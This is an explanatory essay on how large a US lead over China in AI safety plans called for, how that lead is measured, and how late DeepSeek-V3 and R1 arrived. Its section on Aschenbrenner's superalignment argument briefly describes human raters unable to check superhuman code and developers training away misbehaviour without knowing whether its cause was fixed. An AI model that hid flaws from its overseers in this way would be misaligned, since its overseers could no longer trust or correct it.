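# How far ahead of China American AI plans needed to be, and the gap measured since DeepSeek

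## What a lead in AI means and why safety plans depend on it

American writers on AI strategy have often argued that the safety of advanced AI depends on the United States staying ahead of China. They argue that developers who are well ahead can stop to test or repair a system, while developers with a rival close behind will not dare to. On this view, the length of the lead determines how much caution is possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), which called for a lead of about two years. Most measurements have put the lead below one year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind. Epoch AI, a research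 organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the gap averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025.

Comparing those numbers takes some care, because people use the word "lead" for several different quantities.

### Frontier models, chips and ways of catching up

The frontier is the best capability that any AI model has shown at a given date, and a frontier model is one at that level. Since the frontier moves, a model may stay there for only a few months. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 with a score of about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many standard tests, called benchmarks, into one number per model. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. By Epoch AI's count, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from an American developer.

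Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train models and run them for users. A developer short of compute can run fewer experiments, train only smaller models and serve fewer customers. The gap between American and Chinese companies is large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

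US export controls limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Chinese developers can get around the controls in part by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud, and China also makes its own chips. But the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

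The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and customers use the model through an app or a paid API. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, so the gap between the two countries closely resembles the gap between open and closed models. That is why NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, could report a British government study of open-weight models as news of China catching up with America.

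Distillation, in the loose sense now common, means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation is one form of drafting, a word for everything a follower gains from being behind, much as a cyclist saves effort behind another rider. Other forms include published ideas, cheaper data, leaks and theft. Drafting helps a follower get close, but to overtake, it has to find something before the leader does.

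### The lead as a length of time

A lead in AI is a length of time, usually given in months. For each date, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's ECI score and finds the last day when the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap is the time between the two dates. It had grown to its largest, 14 months, by May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The smallest gap was four months.

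The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Unless qualified, "lead", "gap" and "lag" normally mean the backward-looking gap. It is based on past events, whereas the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI itself helps researchers.

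The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that the American frontier climbs steadily from 50 to 60 on some scale between January and July, and the best Chinese model reaches 50 in July. The backward-looking gap in July is six months, however fast Chinese developers improve afterward. The forward-looking gap depends on their pace. If they gain ten points a year, half the American pace, they will reach 60 the following July, so the gap is twelve months. It would be six months at the American pace and three at twice the American pace.

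A developer considering a pause needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long its rival will take to reach the developer's present level. The backward-looking gap is the same length only if the rival covers that ground as fast as the developer did. Building on the developer's work could make the rival faster, and a shortage of chips could make it slower.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is a real example. Using a preliminary ECI score, scaling01 put its backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 put the score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April, at about 161 and extended the trend line of Chinese models to that score. The line reached it in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a 90 per cent band from almost nine months to more than fourteen. Trend lines for the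 two fastest Chinese developers gave a little under nine months. Both forward-looking estimates count from April, so an American developer deciding in July whether to pause would have had less than eight months until March.

Even for a past gap, scaling01 gives a range, because developers release models at intervals and a follower's score nearly always falls between two of the leader's. Kimi K3 scored between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. Counting from the February model gives a gap of 5.3 months, and counting from the March model gives 4.4. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the frontier was no better than the follower, which gives the shorter figure in such cases. Fitting smooth trend lines through all the frontier models, the method scaling01 prefers, gave 6.1 months.

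The lead is also measured from release dates, and developers have their models earlier than that. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI argued that benchmarks cover only public models and American companies keep many of theirs private, so the true gap may be widening while the measured one looks steady. Nobody outside the companies can check this, but it is a reason to think the measured lead is too short, since Chinese developers have released many of their most capable systems.

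### Why a score gap in per cent is not a number of months

News reports often give a score gap, the difference between two models' benchmark results. A score gap does not show how many months one model is behind the other, though a reader may take "five per cent behind" to mean a short delay.

Percentage scores bunch up near the top of a test. On the scale that CAISI uses, every 200 points means three times the odds of solving a given task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Tripling the odds takes a model that solves 50 per cent of its tasks (1 to 1) to 75 per cent (3 to 1), but it takes a model that solves 90 per cent (9 to 1) only to about 96 per cent (27 to 1). The same gain in capability adds 25 percentage points in the middle of the range and about six near the ceiling. So two models near the ceiling of an old test will seem to converge even if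 the follower is as many months behind as ever.

An index without a ceiling removes that distortion, but its points still do not convert to months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. It likened those eight points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An earlier Epoch AI comparison paired seven points with three months. When an American developer releases a model several points better than the last, the score gap widens that same day, but the time gap does not change, because it is counted from when the frontier passed the follower's level.

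The size of a lead also depends on the skill being measured. scaling01 judged Kimi K3's coding comparable to that of current American models, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 included no tests of cyber, biological or chemical capabilities, which would matter most to a safety plan.

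### Safety slack

Safety slack is how long the leading side can delay or slow its work for safety before its rival catches up. A developer that is eight months ahead and pauses for three will, other things equal, be five months ahead when it resumes, because its rival keeps working. Aschenbrenner wrote of "cashing in" part of the lead in this way, perhaps by delaying six months during an intelligence explosion, the hypothesised rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems do the research. A developer can also move chips from capability work to safety work, which slows progress without stopping it. Pacing is the general term for deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

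A leader can safely delay for less time than its full lead, because it will want to still be ahead when the delay ends and it knows the size of its lead only roughly. A national lead gives an individual company room to slow down only if its American competitors slow down too, and scaling01 finds OpenAI and Anthropic on practically the same trajectory on one widely used index.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalises this reasoning in a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for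 enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it roughly an *s* − Δ chance of a good outcome. If it holds back, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. A more careful leader gives the runner-up a reason to cut corners and pass it, so Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, is the highest safety level the leader can keep without being overtaken. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a margin of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. A margin of 0.6 lowers that chance to 40%. Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the margin.

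In this simple model, teams choose once, their capabilities do not change, and Δ is measured in units of capability, so the model does not give a lead in months. It does show why a near tie is the worst case, and why the danger depends on how much each side fears the other's success as well as on the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take the most care when nobody knows any team's capability, and that at full enmity the danger is greatest when every team's capability is known to all. This suggests that publishing measurements of the gap could increase the danger.

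### Needed, predicted and measured leads

Claims about the American lead come in three kinds. A needed lead is a judgement about how much time safety will take. A predicted lead is a forecast, usually with conditions. A measured lead is the gap on certain tests at a certain date in the past.

Situational Awareness discusses the needed, predicted and current leads within a few pages. The needed lead is two years. Aschenbrenner expected Western laboratories to be "well ahead" by default, but he also expected China to steal the key methods and match American capabilities unless those laboratories tightened their security very soon. In 2024, he rated Chinese models as at best comparable to those of second-tier American developers, and noted that the Chinese model Yi-Large had reached the class of GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4 came out.

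Aschenbrenner's two years was the lead he thought necessary, not a forecast, so a measured gap of eight months does not prove him wrong. Judging the forecast he did make requires knowing whether the laboratories tightened their security, and how much of China's progress came from theft, legitimate copying or its own research. The narrow gap does not vindicate him either. It fits his warning that China could become a formidable competitor, but if two years really are necessary, it also means that his plan lacks the lead it depends on. A short measured lead also does not show that a short lead is enough. That depends on how long the safety work takes and how fast capabilities grow in the meantime.

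The same confusion can arise over more cautious work. Recorded Future (2025), a company that sells intelligence on security threats, estimated in May 2025 that Chinese generative models were three to six months behind. It also predicted that China was unlikely to surpass the United States in a sustained way on the timeline it wanted. A lasting Chinese lead would refute that forecast, but a Chinese model beating an American one on some test does not, because the forecast allowed for Chinese models doing better at times or in some sectors.

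## The lead American plans called for before DeepSeek, 2023 to January 2025

When Aschenbrenner called for a two-year lead in June 2024, many people thought the United States already had one. In well-known estimates from 2023 and 2024, well-informed people put Chinese models two to three years behind. They did not say how they arrived at that figure, and Epoch AI's later calculations suggest it was too high.

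### Estimates of two to three years

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an article for Foreign Affairs, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken with thought their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They themselves judged that China trailed by "years, not months", and argued that some Chinese models had been overpraised. WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but its developers had reached that number by combining several models. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded demonstrations, and users later found that it struggled with basic mathematics and translation. Of the Chinese language models they had studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones.

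Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave nearly the same figure. Analytics India Magazine reported that he told an AI conference the United States was ahead by "two or three years, probably", which he called an eternity. In an interview on his website, he said that after visiting China he judged the lead to be two to three years. Fortune (2024) reported that Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, had said China was at least two years behind in generative AI.

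If these people meant the best models, they overestimated the gap, which never exceeded 14 months on Epoch AI's index. The estimate by Toner and her co-authors also looks too long as a forecast. They published it in June 2023, three months after GPT-4 came out, and a Chinese model passed GPT-4 on that index in May 2024, eleven months after they published. Schmidt and Tsai may have had more than models in mind, since a country can be further behind in chips or investment than in its best models.

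In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned a congressional hearing that regulation could slow American companies enough for China to make faster progress. Toner, Xiao and Ding answered that the gap put American policymakers in a position of strength, which gave them room to regulate. Schmidt saw the lead as something to protect and warned that premature regulation could damage American competitiveness. Neither side estimated how many months a given rule would take off the lead, which one would need to know to choose between them.

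Schmidt's later remarks explain why he was reluctant to give up any of the lead. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported him saying that AI "scientists" would speed up research so much that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have a profound advantage. AGI is AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities. "Even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified," he said. He wanted the lead for national power, and TIME described him as calling for an "Apollo program for the age of AI" to win the technology race with China.

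### Why Aschenbrenner wanted two years

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to protect its lead fiercely and then use part of it for safety. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. In his view, the intelligence explosion that led from one to the other might take less than a year.

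Aschenbrenner's military argument in *Situational Awareness* starts from the Gulf War of 1991. By his account, the American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks as Iraq, whose army had had time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner then supposed that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each calendar year would bring more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would create a technology gap at least as wide as the one in 1991. He put the decisive lead at "a year or two or three".

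The comparison depends on that rate of progress, which is a guess, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear deterrence too. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. Factories and drones would take time to build however good the designs were, but he suggested superhuman hacking might be enough without them.

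He also thought that a lead of months could decide a military contest if the intelligence explosion was fast, because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones. So by his reasoning the United States might not need a two-year lead to win. The case for a longer lead comes mainly from safety.

In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter on controlling such systems, he explained why safety would take time. Developers make current models behave largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces what they approve of. This works only if the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, human raters could not tell whether the code contained a security hole. In a fast intelligence explosion, developers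 would go from systems they can judge to systems they cannot in less than a year. Over the same period, the consequences of a failure would grow from an embarrassing answer to a possible catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner was optimistic that researchers could solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. He expected them to align systems somewhat smarter than people, then have those systems do alignment research for the next generation. Handing over the research is the difficult step, because developers would be relying on systems they did not yet fully trust. If an AI misbehaved in a test, they might train it until the bad behaviour stopped without knowing whether they had fixed the cause.

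To find out, they would have to stop or slow down, which was the purpose of his six-month delay. In *IV. The Project*, he imagined officials wondering whether to put off the next training run for three months amid intelligence reports that China had stolen the model and was racing ahead. He wrote that a country with a two-month lead would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly race.

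In the chapter on laboratory security in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compared a lead of one to two years with one of one to two months, and thought the longer lead would give "at least a reasonable margin". So one year was at the lower end of what he considered adequate. Elsewhere he asked for two years, a figure he introduced with the word "say" and never derived. He listed three uses for the time: extra alignment research, defences against newly invented weapons, and decisions by officials who would otherwise be overwhelmed. He gave a length of time only for the alignment research, which was six months.

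A lead of one to two years does fit his other assumptions. Suppose an intelligence explosion takes a full year and the leader adds a six-month delay, so that it finishes after 18 months. If its rival goes through the same process without a delay, the outcome depends on the lead as follows:

| Lead at the start | Where the rival is when the leader finishes |
|---|---|
| 2 years | Six months from starting its own intelligence explosion |
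| 1 year | Halfway through |
| 2 months | Finished four months earlier |

The result depends on how long safety work takes. If the leader needed to delay for two years, a two-year lead would only leave the two sides level. The calculation also assumes that the rival moves no faster than the leader, but Aschenbrenner feared that China would be less cautious and therefore faster.

### Who could spend the lead, and the offer to China

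Aschenbrenner thought Western laboratories would have to coordinate before they could "spend some of our lead", since no company can safely slow down alone. He saw the same problem with security. A laboratory that slowed its research by 10 per cent to protect its secrets might lose ground commercially, but he argued that the United States would be far better off with slower research than with China stealing all of it.

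He doubted that regulation could solve this during an intelligence explosion, when the situation might change every week. He expected the government to take charge instead, in a programme he called The Project. The leading laboratories would merge by 2027 or 2028, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The Project would have the authority to delay a training run, although he was not confident it would be competent.

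The lead would also help with diplomacy. Aschenbrenner thought an early safety treaty with China was fanciful because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. He contrasted it with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built a few more would have gained little. In a race to superintelligence, a country that secretly broke an agreement might gain a decisive advantage in months.

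So he proposed making China an offer only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He wanted a similar offer for a wider group of countries, which would give up their own superintelligence projects. He modelled his proposal on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

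The offer would come when the United States was clearly about to win, which is when China would have the strongest reason to attack American data centres, especially if it believed that superintelligence would make its nuclear weapons useless. Aschenbrenner expected "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, at least early on, but hoped that a decisive lead would persuade China to negotiate because it would know it could not win. However, China may still be able to stop a race it cannot win. Although a two-year lead would give the United States more time for safety, it would also lengthen the period in which China knows it is losing.

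### What Aschenbrenner predicted

Aschenbrenner's only dated comparison, with Yi-Large, showed a Chinese lag of little more than a year, shorter than the lead he wanted. He still wrote that the United States had a lead and only needed to keep it, because he expected the gap to widen if American laboratories kept their secrets.

His reason was that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. Until a couple of years earlier, a company with enough money and chips could build a fairly good model from published research. Aschenbrenner expected progress to depend increasingly on unpublished methods, above all on ways to keep improving models once developers had used up the available training text. A country without those methods would be stuck even with far more computing power.

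He thought that within a few years the American advantage in algorithms might be worth a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build up and a hundredfold advantage about four. He counted some other algorithmic gains separately, and including them would shorten both times. These estimates are consistent with his statement that American laboratories would be "years ahead" by default.

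He did not expect a shortage of chips to hold China back for long. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip gave a half to a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He also estimated that making the processor itself accounted for less than 5 per cent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and that Nvidia chips accounted for 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. Tripling the cost of making the processor would therefore add only about 5 or 6 per cent to the cost of the data centre. He also thought China could build power stations faster than the United States, which would matter if the largest clusters came to need 100 gigawatts.

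The lead he predicted therefore rested mostly on secrets, which can leak. Aschenbrenner thought China could use stolen methods even without the practical experience of the engineers who had developed them, which some people considered necessary. Chinese developers had already shown that they could train large models, and he thought someone could explain the essential method in an hour's call. Unless security improved, he expected the key breakthroughs to reach China within 12 to 24 months. He also thought that if China stole the trained model of an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion even from far behind, and the United States would lose its whole lead.

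He expected open-weight models to remain useful but lag a couple of years behind the frontier. Epoch AI puts their average lag in 2026 at four months.

### The critics, and what Aschenbrenner could answer

In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) disputed the timetable, arguing that language models could not reason, that high-quality training data might run out, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. Some of Kannegieter's evidence is now out of date. He cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model then scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on that first version of the test.

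His policy argument does not depend on those scores. He argued that leaders who believe a contest for national survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything to win it. If AGI is a decade further away, researchers have ten more years to work on safety and governments have more time to build trust. The argument for a long lead is strongest when the dangerous period is short and close. Lee (2024), in *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen this decade, or perhaps ever. Without one, a delay of a few months is much less likely to decide anything permanently.

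Other critics, some of them in the AI safety community, thought powerful AI might well be close but argued that describing it as a race between nations helps cause the race. Once officials see a technology as a matter of national survival, they accept emergency spending and secrecy, and they stop considering a moratorium or a joint international project. Believing in a race may also bring dangerous AI sooner, since few governments would spend trillions of dollars on AGI unless they thought a rival was about to build it.

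The same critics doubted that a government would ever use its lead to work on safety. After years of believing that every month counted, the officials running a crash programme might not notice or accept that they were far enough ahead to stop. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb programme had failed. Toner, Xiao and Ding had made a related point in 2023, recalling that American officials in the Cold War based policy on a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist.

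Aschenbrenner had anticipated part of this, writing in *IV. The Project* that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive". He expected the government to wake up to AI much as it had to Covid in early 2020, when American officials played down the virus and then, within weeks, shut down the country and approved trillions in spending. He thought this would happen whether or not anyone called for it. He argued that if the government was going to step in anyway, it should do so a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, while there was still time to secure the laboratories and organise a competent project.

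This answers the complaint about the government project better than the complaint about the race. Aschenbrenner predicted that officials would eventually take control, but he also wrote in *V. Parting Thoughts* that "America must lead" and therefore could not simply pause, and those are recommendations. He thought the Chinese Communist Party had probably not yet fully grasped the importance of AGI and did not claim that China was already racing, but he asked readers to plan on the assumption that the Party would come to grasp it. In the same chapter he conceded that he had almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong.

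His strongest reply is that cheating would make any agreement unstable. Some critics answered that an agreement might be easier before superintelligence exists, because no country would have to give up a weapon it already had. They pointed to the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected partly because the United States already had the bomb. They also thought each country might be able to watch the other for a secret project, since building superintelligence would require very large facilities. Neither side of the debate had evidence about whether China would accept inspections or whether inspections would catch a violation in time.

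### Calls for a lead without a number

Between October 2024 and January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the White House and a congressional commission all called for American leadership in AI without saying how many months' lead they wanted. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed an "entente" of democracies that would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporary, by moving quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use the advantage for military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. This offer resembles Aschenbrenner's, but Amodei's entente was mainly a way for democracies to prevail, and he did not set aside part of the lead for a safety delay.

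President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in the same month. He wanted the United States to lead the world in developing safe and secure AI, and its defence and intelligence agencies to make more use of AI, but he set no target in months for the lead. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The recommendation did not specify the length of the lead or present the race as a way to buy time for safety.

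On 6 January 2025, the Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) opened by urging the incoming administration to establish "a historic advantage" for the United States and the free world, but did not say there how long that lead should be. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and to be able to design new weapons. They argued on national security grounds and favoured strong export controls.

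## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: what they matched and how late, December 2024 to spring 2025

Two weeks after Amodei and Pottinger called for a "historic advantage" over China, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 less than seven weeks earlier. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which came out on 24 December 2024 and roughly matched the American chat models of the previous summer.

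Few people outside the industry noticed V3, but R1 caused a shock. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent, cutting its market value by roughly $600 billion. A couple of months later, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the council's president, Michael Froman, recalled "a fair degree of panic" in Washington and talk of a Sputnik moment.

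### V3's design and training run

An ordinary language model uses all of its parameters to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of V3's parameters sit in small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a routing step scores the experts and passes the token to the few that score highest. Meta's Llama 3.1, a large open-weight model without experts, used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token.

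The router can easily end up choosing the same few experts, which leaves the others idle and wastes chips. Earlier developers usually discouraged this with a penalty during training, but a heavy penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the routing scores after each training step, lowering them for overused experts and raising them for underused ones. It also compressed the model's running record of the text it has processed, and did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster.

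Much of this was already known. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixtures of experts back to GShard, a 2020 Google system, and notes that DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had made the H800 for Chinese customers to comply with the American export rules of 2022, giving it slower links between chips than the H100. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China as well in October 2023. Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model like V3, because its experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four of its eight-chip machines, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was still moving.

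### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3's main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months and took 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000, and turning it into a chat assistant took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total, 2.788 million, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get a cost of $5.576 million.

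DeepSeek said in the same passage that this figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, since it is only chip time multiplied by a price. The $10,000 for the last stage looks especially incomplete, because V3 learned partly from answers written by an internal version of R1, and the 5,000 hours almost certainly do not include the chip time used to build R1.

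According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data. But DeepSeek had disclosed most of those omissions. The mistake was comparing the cost of one training run with an American company's whole budget.

In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (29 January 2025), Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure but compared it with the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he put at "a few $10M's", not billions. He also cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, though he said he could not be sure they were true. If they were, training V3 used about 4 per cent of DeepSeek's chips for two months, and the company's total spending was not vastly different from that of the American laboratories.

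### How R1 learned to reason

V3 learned mainly by predicting text. To make R1, DeepSeek added a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It used a program instead of human raters to reward answers. The program compared mathematical results with known solutions or ran the model's code against tests.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first described an experiment called R1-Zero. It started from V3 before any chat training and showed it no human examples of reasoning. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer *i* earned a reward *r*ᵢ for being correct and properly laid out. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the group:

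*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training made the model more likely to write answers with a positive *A* and less likely to write those with a negative *A*. If four of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the other twelve earn 0, leaving layout aside, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an *A* of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, they have the same *A* and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

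R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work, revisit earlier steps and try other approaches without having been shown examples of doing so.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak outside reasoning tasks. To fix this, DeepSeek gave R1 a few thousand examples of clearly expressed reasoning, trained it on checkable problems as it had R1-Zero, and then added general tasks and rewards for being helpful and harmless. R1 scored 83.3 per cent on a test of following instructions, against 46.6 for R1-Zero. Its AIME score hardly changed, at 79.8 per cent, and it did slightly worse than R1-Zero on graduate-level science questions.

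The method works only as well as the checker that scores the model's answers. DeepSeek found no reliable automatic reward for writing, and it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took so long to run. R1 fixed 49 per cent of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, compared with 42 per cent for V3. So when people said that R1 had caught up with o1, they mostly meant in mathematics, competition programming and science questions.

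### How late the two models were

The table counts from the American release to the Chinese one.

| Chinese model | American model | American release | Chinese release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to pass GPT-4 on the ECI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 24 December 2024 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 20 June 2024 | 24 December 2024 | 6.1 |
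| DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | 22 October 2024 | 24 December 2024 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 5 December 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 1.5 |

The fairest estimate of V3's lag is six to seven months. DeepSeek compared it with the May version of GPT-4o and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 tests. V3 beat GPT-4o on 20 of them, so the 7.4 months between their releases is, if anything, too long an estimate. V3 beat Claude, which came out two months before it, on 16, but Claude was well ahead on graduate science questions (65 per cent to 59) and on SWE-bench Verified (51 to 42), so two months is probably too short. DeepSeek ran the tests itself, and V3's mathematics scores are a little flattering because it was trained on R1's answers. That gave it some of the benefit of the new reasoning methods,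 while the models it was compared with were chat models from the previous generation. When DeepSeek trained an older model on R1's answers in the same way, its score on one mathematics test rose from 75 to 83 per cent.

Amodei's figure was slightly longer because he counted from when models were trained, not when they were released. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. He concluded that V3 was close to American models "7-10 months older".

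R1's lag is harder to determine. The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) rates R1's reasoning on a par with o1's, and Amodei thought the two models had similar results. V3 had already beaten o1-preview on one mathematics benchmark a month before R1 came out. On the usual backward-looking measure, R1 should be compared with the full o1, which it trailed by six or seven weeks.

But December is when OpenAI finished and released o1, and an early version, o1-preview, had already shown everyone in September that the approach worked. For a safety plan, the useful measure is how long a rival takes to reproduce a new kind of capability after seeing it, and by that measure R1 took a little over four months. That is also the smallest gap Epoch AI found on its index between 2023 and the end of 2025. The six-week figure, counted from December, is better treated as a lower limit.

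Either way, the delay fell from 14 months in the GPT-4 generation to about half that with V3 and less than a third with R1.

R1 is evidence against part of Aschenbrenner's forecast, that unpublished methods would keep American laboratories ahead. OpenAI kept the details of one such method, reinforcement learning on reasoning, to itself and showed users only o1's final answer, yet DeepSeek had a working version within months and then published how it was done. It is disputed whether distillation from American models helped DeepSeek.

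One should be careful about extending the trend, though, because the lag is shortest on the day the follower releases a model and grows until its next release. R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI. OpenAI's o3-mini, released 11 days later, scored 141.0, which is within the margin of error, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 when it went on sale in April. Alibaba's Qwen3, released on 29 April, scored no higher than R1 had in January. If no other Chinese model had done better in the meantime, the lag counted from o1's release had grown from six weeks to nearly five months by then.

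### Amodei's case that DeepSeek was on trend

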